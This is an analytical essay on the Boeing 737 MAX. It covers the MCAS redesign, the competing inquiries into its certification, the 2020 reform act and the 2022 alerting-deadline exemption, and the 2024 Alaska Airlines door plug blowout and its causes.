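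Boeing also revised eight emergency procedures, and airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft before it returned to service. MAX pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid and did not recommend until January 2020.

This time the FAA delegated none of the compliance findings on the MCAS changes. In its August 2020 summary, the FAA reported that more than 40 of its staff had worked on them full time, for a total of over 60,000 hours. That team was almost as large as the FAA's entire Boeing oversight office.

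Boeing may still have influenced part of the work. The Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This is serious because Boeing's original hazard rating had depended on reaction times. But the new design depended on them much less, so overstating pilots' speed would have done less harm than in 2012.

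The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, and US airlines resumed MAX flights in December. Canada and the European Union lifted their groundings in January 2021, after completing their own reviews. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

Canada and the EU accepted the new MCAS. Unlike the FAA, they also let pilots stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The vibration had distracted the crews in both accidents. The European regulator also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches.

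The European regulator also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. With two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but often cannot identify the faulty one. It can switch MCAS off, but the faulty sensor may still set off other warnings. A third reading would allow the computer to reject whichever reading disagrees with the other two. Boeing agreed to develop a system that calculates this third reading from other measurements, first for the larger MAX 10 and then for aircraft already in service. The regulator therefore let the MAX fly again before the system was ready.

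## What the inquiries found and where they disagree (2019 to 2022)

While Boeing redesigned MCAS, investigators in several countries examined how the first version had got into service. They came to agree on most of the facts but differed over the cause, partly because they had different questions to answer and different evidence.

### Seven inquiries with different tasks

Two of the inquiries were accident investigations, one by Indonesia's KNKT and one by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau. Such bodies look for causes and do not assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both because the aircraft was American-made. In September 2019, before either investigation had finished, it sent the FAA seven recommendations, all on the assumptions that manufacturers make about pilots.

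The other four inquiries examined certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had an independent chairman, Christopher Hart, and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. None of the members from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX. The panel studied only the flight controls and spent two weeks on compliance documents held by Boeing. Export controls and the confidentiality of the accident investigations limited what it could see. Hart told senators that no regulator had previously asked for an international review of its certification process and published the result. Members could make recommendations without consensus, and the panel did not measure how many members agreed.

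Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, appointed five aviation experts to a separate Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) bases its conclusions on about six months of meetings with the FAA, Boeing, unions, trade associations, NASA and Airbus. The members called their approach "collaborative, not investigatory", and they did not investigate the accidents or evaluate any software. People may speak more freely to such a committee, but it would have trouble noticing when they leave something out.

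The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had the largest body of evidence. Over 18 months, its staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from whistleblowers, and the committee held five hearings. But only the Democratic staff wrote the report. At the request of Chao and several members of Congress, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited the FAA's certification guidance and its oversight of Boeing's ODA unit.

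| Inquiry | Published | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | September 2019 | Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not allow for several alarms at once |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | October 2019 | The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently, and the rules did not require a whole-aircraft analysis |
| KNKT | October 2019 | Nine factors contributed, among them MCAS's design, the sensor repair and the crew's handling |
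| Special Committee | January 2020 | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, which is effective but needs reform |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | September 2020 | Boeing made faulty assumptions and concealed information, and the FAA's oversight suffered from regulatory capture |
| Department of Transportation OIG | February 2021 | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, but weak guidance and poor communication left the FAA misunderstanding MCAS |
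| Ethiopian investigators | December 2022 | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false sensor data |

### The defence of delegation

The Special Committee thought the FAA had properly decided its level of involvement in certifying the MAX. The agency at first kept 58 of the 93 certification plans and delegated 35, or 38 per cent, which is probably the figure the international panel reported as "approximately 40%". The FAA delegated more as its confidence in the design grew, but it kept responsibility for the flight controls for several years. Both Boeing and the FAA tested MCAS in certification flights.

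Those years of review are a weaker defence than they seem, because for most of that time MCAS was still the smaller system from before Boeing's 2016 redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

The committee's other main argument was the safety record. The fatality rate for air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. The decline looks steeper because fiscal year 1996 included the losses of TWA flight 800 and ValuJet flight 592. Both MAX crashes fell within fiscal year 2019, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019, but the figure evidently excludes them. With about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 means about six deaths. Adding the 346 people killed in the two MAX crashes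 would raise the rate to roughly 35. The safety record of US airlines is a poor test of how well the FAA certifies aircraft that airlines fly worldwide.

The committee warned that dismantling delegation could destroy the collaboration and expertise that safety depended on. It also wanted the FAA to address undue pressure on companies' representatives and clarify when those representatives could speak to the agency's specialists. Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reported that the committee made 29 recommendations.

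Politicians disagreed about the report. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said it "clearly dispels the narrative that our aviation certification system is broken", according to Ripon Advance. Maria Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees aviation, wrote to Chao the day after its release. She judged that it "falls short", according to the headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020).

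### The charge of regulatory capture

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the FAA's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The committee cited managers who had overruled their own specialists and the staff survey in which many employees complained of industry influence.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave a less damning explanation, that the FAA had too few experienced staff and knew too little about MCAS. An agency that lacked information would be expected to act once it had some, even if a captured agency might still side with the company. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered emergency action but left the aircraft in service, which doesn't fit either explanation neatly.

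The angle-of-attack disagree alert is a better test, because the rule was clear and the FAA eventually had the facts. Its acting administrator told the House committee in July 2019 that Boeing had been required to deliver aircraft with a working alert. Fourteen months later, the committee found that the FAA had still not held Boeing accountable. DeFazio, the committee's chair, and Larsen, the chair of its aviation subcommittee, later asked the inspector general to review the FAA's "refusal to exercise proper oversight". They said that more than 80 per cent of MAXs had the fault. Lack of information cannot explain the FAA's inaction after July 2019, although it might have had other reasons for not pursuing an alert that it did not consider critical to safety.

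The criticism came from both parties. Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, ordered a staff investigation after whistleblowers came forward in April 2019. His staff concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. The allegation is serious, but the staff did not present it as proven.

The international panel was neutral on delegation as a policy. It noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and thought that even extensive delegation was compatible with safety if the regulator stayed closely involved. But it was not neutral on MCAS, where it believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The panel and the Special Committee could therefore both support delegation in general while disagreeing about whether the FAA had used it well on the MAX.

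In a 2021 audit, the inspector general came closer to the panel's view. He made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, and doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably identify the next serious risk in Boeing's unit. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the audit's judgment that "much work remains".

### How much weight the pilots and mechanics bear

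KNKT did not rank its nine factors. Several concerned Boeing's design and its assumptions about crews. Others concerned the miscalibrated sensor, the missing entries in the aircraft's log and the Lion Air crew's difficulty managing the emergency. KNKT noted that instructors had seen similar weaknesses in the two pilots during training.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure defended the pilots by citing their experience. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, including 103 on the MAX. However, the Ethiopian first officer had just 207 hours on the 737. Flying hours are also only a rough guide to how someone will handle an emergency, so they do not answer KNKT's point about the training records. The committee also quoted Dan Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union,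 as saying that the claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes was "presumptuous and not supported by fact."

The dispute sharpened in December 2022, when Ethiopia published its final report. Ethiopia named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and blamed the false sensor data on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The American safety board agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures and that Ethiopia should have acknowledged this. It also thought that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. The French investigators, who had helped to read the flight recorders, also objected that Ethiopia had given too little attention to the crew's performance.

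National interests may have affected these judgments. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the American board represented the country where the aircraft was built. Still, the board did not shield Boeing from all blame, since it had criticised the company's assumptions about pilots in 2019.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate whether a crew could have saved the aircraft from whether the design should have depended on the crew doing so. The Americans may be right that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered, but in the earlier hypothetical fleet, the single-sensor design was acceptable only if at least 999 in 1,000 crews responded in time. The crew's mistakes help explain why one flight crashed and another landed, but they do not make the design acceptable.

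Better maintenance would have prevented some false sensor readings, probably including the one on the Lion Air aircraft, but it could not have prevented every sensor failure, such as one caused by a bird strike. In October 2019 the FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor. The Lion Air mechanic had given investigators photographs of his work that turned out to show another aircraft. A whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of opening the crashed aircraft's maintenance records after the accident, although nobody has established that staff altered them.

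Hart suggested treating the MAX as a new kind of problem. When the FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the 787 in 2013, the aircraft had failed mechanically and the pilots' skill did not matter. On the MAX, automation failed in a way that only some pilots could handle. He expected more such cases, and thought that more reliable automation would make training harder because instructors would struggle to predict which failures to practise.

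The Special Committee found that the FAA had no means of influencing how foreign airlines trained pilots or maintained American aircraft. This seems a strong reason to design an aircraft for the range of crews who will fly it. The international panel also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the stabilizer wheel by hand, which the Ethiopian crew had been unable to do.

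### Whether meeting the rules should count as safety

The House committee treated the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system was broken. The Special Committee and the inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. But following a certification process is different from meeting every technical requirement, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure about the second. It asked the FAA to look again at several points:

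- The panel could not work out how Boeing had shown compliance with a newer autopilot rule, because the MAX's autopilot did not switch off when the stick shaker activated.
- MCAS might count as a system for identifying stalls. If so, its dependence on one sensor would not meet accepted FAA guidance.
- One rule concerns control of the aircraft after the stabilizer has moved out of position for three seconds. Boeing calculated this at 0.2 degrees a second, giving 0.6 degrees. MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees a second, which gives 0.81 degrees.

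Boeing had also made a questionable probability calculation. It had rated an MCAS malfunction as major in normal flight but hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. A hazardous malfunction may occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the system's failure probability by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. By this method, a system that fails once in 10,000 flight hours would still pass. The panel thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

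The rules themselves also had gaps. The Changed Product Rule covered changes to an aircraft and areas affected by those changes. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside both categories. But a false reading from one of them could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. The panel wanted the FAA to examine "areas affecting a change" as well.

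Boeing's analysis of sensor failures shows how a method that looks cautious can miss a danger. The company examined what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings, and rated it catastrophic. It did not examine lesser cases, including false readings from a single sensor, because it assumed the worst case covered them. It also did not update the analysis after adding MCAS, because the worst case could not be rated any more severe. European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit the analysis for certification, but it remained an internal document.

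The Special Committee reported that every expert it asked said a completely new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer. That is hard to reconcile with an exception Boeing obtained for the MAX's cockpit alerts. New airliners since the early 1980s have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Every Boeing airliner family except the 737 has one. The FAA accepted that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, an argument the Changed Product Rule allows for modified aircraft. Such a system would not have stopped MCAS, but the House committee suggests it might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

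The panel recommended that manufacturers aim first for a safe design, with compliance following from it. Some Boeing engineers had described their work to the panel as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them. Boeing's own design instructions were stricter than the FAA's because they called for removing a hazard or designing protection against it before relying on the pilot. The panel found that Boeing had not followed those instructions with MCAS.

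A good argument for sticking to compliance is that manufacturers need to know in advance what they have to do, and rivals need to face the same demands. If the law only told manufacturers A and B to build safe aircraft, each could decide what that meant, and both would again be tempted to settle doubtful questions in the cheapest way. The panel did not propose a rule that general, and most of its recommendations would add requirements, such as analysing the whole aircraft and submitting the analysis of multiple failures. The disagreement is over how much a regulator should be able to demand when a design has passed every test and still looks dangerous.

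### Testing the claim that competition was the cause

The House committee listed pressure to compete with the A320neo first among its five themes. It found that in 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours of work retesting the MAX's electronics after changes. The company also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. But nobody has shown that the hours Boeing cut would have exposed the problem with MCAS, which the company expanded in 2016.

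Comparing the MAX with two other aircraft gives a rough test of the claim:

| | A320neo | 787 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faced competition between Airbus and Boeing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updated an older design | Yes | No | Yes |
| Built by Boeing and certified by the FAA under ODA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Had a design flaw that led to a worldwide grounding | No | Yes | Yes |

All three programmes faced competition, so competition alone cannot have caused the failure. A certification failure does not require an old design either, because the 787 was new and its batteries still caught fire. Boeing built both grounded aircraft, the 737 MAX and the 787, and the FAA certified them. A later Senate Commerce Committee document, based on whistleblowers' accounts, describes schedule pressure and ignored warnings from specialist engineers on both programmes.

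The comparison has limits. Boeing was catching up, so the two companies did not face equal pressure, and new engines were harder to fit on the 737, which sits low to the ground. Three programmes are too few to separate the effects of Boeing's culture from those of the FAA's oversight, and a battery fire that killed nobody is a very different failure from MCAS. Still, the comparison is evidence against the view that rivalry alone produces unsafe aircraft.

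Economists have studied airlines more than manufacturers. Devra Golbe, in a 1986 article in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, found no clear relationship between airlines' profits and accidents. Nancy Rose, in a 1990 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, examined 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with more accidents, particularly at smaller carriers. Her result gives some support to the idea that financial pressure harms safety. But an airline saving money on maintenance is in a different position from a manufacturer designing an aircraft, and low profits can have causes other than competition. Boeing and Airbus have also dominated the market for large airliners since 1997, which leaves very few manufacturers to compare.

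One aircraft's failure is weak evidence about the effects of competition in general. Suppose that, under one theory, any new airliner programme has a 1 in 20 chance of a failure like the MAX's. Under a rival theory, intense competition doubles that chance to 1 in 10. The MAX's failure is twice as likely under the second theory, while the A320neo's success is slightly less likely. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should now give the second about a 65 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent would take four or five failures in competitive programmes and no successes. Even 65 per cent is too high, because people chose to study the MAX after it had crashed.

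Boeing's emails and contracts connect competition for orders to the promise of low-cost training, and that promise to engineers' reluctance to add cockpit alerts. This is good evidence that competition influenced safety decisions on this aircraft, but one case cannot show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. The MAX also shows that such a failure can happen even with a legal minimum, a specialist regulator and an excellent safety record all in place.

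## The reform law of 2020 and the extension Congress gave Boeing

Congress responded to the inquiries by raising the legal minimum. On 21 December 2020, a month after the FAA let the MAX fly again, it passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) as part of a large spending bill, and President Trump signed it six days later. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Act repealed two parts of a 2018 law in which Congress had told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, welcomed the change, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*.

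Most of the Act's main sections answer a particular failure on the MAX. Each also leaves some decisions to the manufacturer.

### What a manufacturer has to disclose

Under the Act, the FAA must require airliner manufacturers to give it certain safety-critical information, even where it has delegated the related findings to the company's own staff. The information covers:

- how a system works and how it can fail, if it can change the flight path or operate vital controls without a command from the pilots
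- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- the safety assessments for these automatic systems, and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS belongs in the first group regardless of its hazard rating. The manufacturer must also report any later change that would materially alter what it has submitted, and the flight manuals must describe such systems. These duties address two failures on the MAX. Boeing did not update its certification documents after expanding MCAS in 2016, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

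The manufacturer still judges which failures it expects to be hazardous and which changes are material. Boeing's test pilot described his slow response in 2012 as catastrophic, but the company rated the malfunction as major, so Boeing could have argued that the third group did not cover the malfunction. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing had offered Southwest $1 million per aircraft as a guarantee on pilot training.

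A separate section covers aircraft that do not match their approved design. Most MAXs were in this category because their sensor-disagreement alert did not work. A manufacturer that knowingly presents such an aircraft for an airworthiness certificate can now be liable for up to $1 million per aircraft. If 80 per cent of the 387 MAXs in service in March 2019 had the fault, the theoretical maximum would have been about $310 million, minus the amount for any aircraft delivered before Boeing knew about it.

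### Delegation and the people who do the work

The Act also limits what the FAA may delegate. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, alone or together with other failures, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind the feature before delegating compliance findings or the review of the safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt. On the MAX, the FAA delegated MCAS without testing Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly.

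This limit works only if someone recognises how dangerous a feature could be, and the manufacturer produces the first hazard rating. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as "major" in normal flight, which would not have triggered the limit, but it rated the same malfunction as "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres, so the limit would probably have applied anyway. However, the limit ends once the FAA has checked the assumptions. If the FAA had checked them before the 2016 redesign, it could have delegated certification of MCAS and then depended on Boeing to report that it had expanded the system.

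Since January 2022, companies that design aircraft have needed the FAA's approval for every new member of their ODA units. Under the earlier policy, companies chose these members themselves. The agency has 30 days to decide and can withdraw its approval at any time. Congress also told the FAA to check the qualifications of existing members at airliner manufacturers within 18 months. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, so the FAA had to check more than 80 of them a month. The company still nominates, pays and supervises the members, and better qualifications may not make an engineer more willing to contradict a manager.

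To address that problem, Congress made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Supervisors who do so can be fined personally. Interference means threats, harassment and other "blatant or egregious" behaviour intended to influence the member, or giving the member other duties that conflict with the work. Members report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends its results to the FAA. Neither the company nor the agency may stop a member from talking to FAA staff, so Boeing could no longer limit those conversations to documented technical matters.

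These rules address some of the complaints in Boeing's 2016 survey. They would have done little about the emails of June 2016, in which colleagues assured one another that pilots would cope, because a reassuring email is not harassment. The Act protects a representative who wants to raise a concern with the FAA, but its rules for unit members do not require anyone to do so.

The whistleblower section has a similar gap. It bars manufacturers and their suppliers from punishing employees who report an actual or alleged violation of aviation safety law. But the FAA's draft review of MCAS in early 2019 found no violation, so an engineer who had warned that the design was legal but dangerous might not have been protected.

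Other sections concern FAA managers, whom the House committee had accused of siding with Boeing. A manufacturer can still appeal a technical decision up to the FAA's administrator, but the agency's head of aviation safety must now explain each appeal decision in writing, and senior officials must disclose private contacts with the manufacturer about the appeal. The FAA may no longer pay its staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

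### Pilots' reactions and promises about training

The Act's training rules come closest to addressing the commercial origins of the MAX's problems. Until the FAA has decided what training a new airliner needs, a company applying to certify it may not promise buyers a particular level of training without a clear disclaimer. The company also may not offer them rebates or other financial incentives connected with training. These rules are plainly a response to Boeing's contract with Southwest. Read strictly, though, they cover only a company that has already applied for a certificate, and Boeing signed that contract in December 2011, some weeks before it applied.

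Applicants will also have to show that their assumptions about how fast pilots react are realistic, based on tests or other technical evidence and on what experts generally accept. Such a rule would have covered the assumption underlying the MCAS hazard rating. But the requirement takes effect only after the FAA holds an expert review and issues regulations to carry out the recommendations it considers necessary. Congress set no deadline for those regulations.

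Manufacturers must also have a safety management system, which is a set of company-wide procedures for finding and dealing with hazards. It must include confidential reporting for employees and a way for airlines and pilots to tell the manufacturer whether its design assumptions prove correct in service. This addresses Boeing's habit of using the same assumptions about pilots for all its models. The company runs the system, and the FAA approves and inspects it. The inspector general had recommended oversight of this kind in 2015, and the FAA's unions distrusted it in 2017. With such a system in June 2016, Boeing could have recorded the concern about repeated activation and still closed the case with the answer it actually gave.

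### How far the FAA has carried out the Act

Many of these duties depend on FAA rules or policies, several of which came late:

| Reform | Date set by the Act | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of new unit members | 1 January 2022 | Was still planning a supplementary policy in November 2022 |
| Rules on safety assessments | 27 December 2022 | Proposed a rule that month and issued it in August 2024 |
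| Rule on safety management systems | About January 2023 | Issued it in April 2024 |
| Disclosure of safety-critical information | None for the main duty | Issued an interim policy in November 2023 and proposed a rule in January 2024 |

The first entry comes from an action plan by the FAA (2022). It shows that the agency's policy was unfinished almost a year after the requirement began, but does not prove that the agency had failed to approve individual members. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) was about 15 months late. It also covers charter and commuter airlines and air tour companies, which may have made it harder to write.

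The FAA first addressed disclosure in a notice to its staff, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, and then proposed a permanent rule in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). The rule would require applicants to submit a certification plan containing this information. It would also give holders of existing certificates 90 days to submit any relevant information they knew of but had not yet submitted. The agency expected the extra cost to be minimal because manufacturers already provided much of this material.

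That is less reassuring than it sounds, since under the existing practice the certification engineers had not learned of the enlarged MCAS. An older regulation already required companies with ODA units to report any condition that could lead the FAA to find a product unsafe. But a company that has persuaded itself that pilots will cope has nothing to report under that rule. The new duty is better because a company must describe a system like MCAS even if it thinks the system is safe.

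The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is harder to credit to the Act. It deals largely with latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a device and its backup each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and losing both is catastrophic. If the crew learns of either failure within the hour, the chance of losing both in any one hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit of 1 in a billion. But if a failed backup can go unnoticed for up to 10,000 hours, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will already have failed when the main device does. The risk is then about 500 times the limit. The new rule requires manufacturers to control such combinations and makes the criteria more consistent across aircraft systems.

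The FAA traces this work to expert groups it began setting up in 1992 and to recommendations from 2010. European regulators had adopted the corresponding changes by January 2020. The limit on hidden failures would not have caught MCAS, because one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it, and the failure set off several alarms, so it was not hidden. Congress had also asked for realistic pilot reaction times and new assessments after each significant design change, but neither is among the main changes in the FAA's overview of the rule.

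One part of the package does bear on MCAS. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to give its certification engineers guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identified and justified the assumptions behind their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA published guidance on this with the 2024 rule, seven years after it certified the MAX.

Staffing will affect how much these rules achieve. The Act authorised $27 million a year to recruit and keep engineers and other experts, but only for 2021 to 2023. The FAA reauthorisation bill that Congress passed in 2024 included a section to renew some of the Act's provisions and another on training ODA unit members.

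### The deadline for modern cockpit alerts

On 27 December 2022, while the FAA was writing these rules, one part of the Act took effect. It barred the FAA from approving an airliner unless its cockpit alerts distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories, and helped pilots decide which problem to tackle first. The MAX had no such system, because the FAA had earlier accepted that adding one would be impractical. The deadline did not affect the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which already had their certificates, but the smaller MAX 7 and larger MAX 10 were still waiting for theirs.

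According to Shepardson's *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver* (2022), Boeing lobbied for months to have the deadline lifted. It had more than 1,000 orders for the two new versions, and it reportedly threatened to cancel both versions (American Machinist, *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline*, 2022). Maria Cantwell, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, drafted a compromise, which Reuters' *Key U.S. senator backs Boeing push to lift 737 MAX extension deadline* describes as an exception for the two versions in return for safety improvements to every MAX. Congressional leaders put it into another large spending bill, which became law on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline.

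People commonly call the result an extension, but the law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, contains no new deadline. The alerting requirement simply does not apply to any aircraft whose manufacturer sought approval before 27 December 2020. In exchange, Boeing has to fit two features, or equivalents that the FAA accepts:

- a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements
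- a way for pilots to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts.

One year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, every newly built MAX must have these features. Two years after that, nobody may fly a MAX without them. Boeing has to bear the cost.

### What each side wanted

Boeing argued for "commonality", as The American Prospect (2022) reported in an article critical of the waiver. Pilots often move between versions of the same aircraft, and a MAX 10 with different alerts from a MAX 8 could confuse them. Boeing's managers had defended limited training for the first MAX with a similar argument. The argument has some merit, but it would justify keeping an old alerting system for as long as any aircraft in the family had one.

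Airlines that already flew the MAX had reason to support Boeing's position, since a second alerting system would have meant more training and less freedom to move pilots between aircraft. Those with orders also stood to lose their deliveries if Boeing cancelled the planes.

Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022) reports that some aviation unions warned of job losses. Families of people killed in the crashes opposed lifting the deadline, as did DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, and Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. They could cite the House committee's view that better alerts might have helped both crews. Cantwell defended her version as much stronger than the earlier "no-strings-attached approach."

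### Whether Congress got a fair exchange

The deadline would have given the MAX 7 and MAX 10 better alerts or kept them out of service, but it would have done nothing for the MAX 8s and MAX 9s already flying. The exchange covers every version. The FAA's 2018 forecast assumed a fleet of 4,800 MAXs. If 1,000 of those were MAX 7s and MAX 10s, the exchange would do more good than the deadline as long as the two features provided at least 21 per cent of the benefit of a full alerting system on each aircraft. They may well do so, since a false stall warning distracted the crews in both accidents.

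That calculation makes the deal look better than it was, because Boeing had already promised the European regulator that it would add the extra angle-of-attack source to the whole fleet. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* says that many people considered the upgrades inevitable. Congress mainly added a legal deadline and a requirement that Boeing pay for the upgrades.

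The deadline is also weak because it depends on when the MAX 10 is certified. The FAA had still not certified that aircraft when it published *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* in December 2025. Even if it had done so that day, airlines could have flown unmodified MAXs until December 2028, ten years after the Lion Air crash. If Boeing cancelled the MAX 10, the three-year period would never begin.

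Congress had a better reason for lifting the original deadline. The 2020 Act had tied the alerting rule to the date of approval, whereas certification rules normally depend on the date of application. Boeing's obligations therefore depended partly on how fast the FAA worked, and both the company and the agency had a reason to rush two certifications before the end of 2022. The 2022 law removed that pressure and kept the requirement for designs submitted later by any manufacturer.

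The exemption was therefore defensible, but Congress got little in return and set a bad precedent. It could at least have set a calendar date for the retrofits. Congress cannot have overlooked the two versions in 2020, because the same section of the Act names both. It granted the exemption when a large company was about to lose more than 1,000 orders because of the rule, and a smaller manufacturer would have had less leverage. Manufacturers A and B would have reason to doubt that Congress would hold them to the same minimum once it became expensive for one of them.

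## The door plug, the criminal case and the return of delegated authority (2021 to 2026)

On 5 January 2024, a year after Congress granted that exemption, a panel about the size of a door tore off the left side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The failure had nothing to do with flight-control software. The two seats beside the hole happened to be empty. The cockpit door flew open and struck a flight attendant, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and turned back. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries.

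The panel was a door plug, which closes an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Four bolts keep it from sliding upwards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), that the bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months before the accident. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over many flights until it slipped past the fittings that held it in.

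### How the bolts went missing

When Boeing built the Alaska aircraft, it assembled 737s at Renton from fuselages that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, made in Kansas. The NTSB pieced together the events of September 2023 from production records, text messages and a photograph:

- **1 September:** Boeing staff find five faulty rivets next to the plug, which Spirit has to put right.
- **6 September:** A contractor for Spirit records that he has replaced the rivets. Boeing's inspectors find fresh paint over the old ones. He later says he confused the aircraft with another.
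- **17 September:** The dispute reaches the third level of Boeing's management. A note in the tracking system states that anyone removing the plug must first write a removal record.
- **18 September:** Someone opens the plug without writing one.
- **19 September:** Someone closes it in the evening, when nobody from the team responsible for doors is on duty. A photograph of the cabin shows three of the four bolt positions empty, with the fourth out of view.
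- **20 September:** An inspector signs off the area. Wall panels already cover the plug.

The investigators never learned who opened or closed the door plug. The missing record of that work would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required an inspection afterwards. Without it, the inspector had no record that anyone had worked on the plug.

Boeing had made this mistake easy. The only member of the door team who had experience opening plugs was on leave on both days. The job was rare: there were records of it on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and September 2023, at a factory that built at least 30 a month. The instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than requirements. Boeing had revised them 11 times in a decade, and one executive told investigators that attempts to clarify them had made them more complicated.

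### A production failure

The fault was in this one aircraft, which did not match the design approved in its type certificate. The airworthiness certificate is supposed to confirm that match. A design flaw would have affected every aircraft of the type, as MCAS did. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the day after the accident, and inspectors checked all but two and found the bolts in place on every one. Spirit had built the plug to the approved drawings and fitted the bolts before the fuselage reached Renton.

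Still, the design did little to protect against human error. Someone could close the plug without its bolts and it would look shut. Boeing has since designed a version with cords that keep removed bolts hanging in view, and two extra devices that workers must engage before they can fit the wall panels. The NTSB recommended adding these features to aircraft already in service. Like MCAS, the old plug was safe only if somebody did the right thing at the right moment, although it is far more reasonable to expect a mechanic to reinstall bolts than to expect a pilot to diagnose MCAS in seconds.

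In its news release *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the NTSB also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems. The parts-removal instructions had come up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 suspected violations, none of which specifically cited those instructions. The agency normally destroyed its records of such cases five years after closing them, so an inspector could not easily see that a problem went back a decade.

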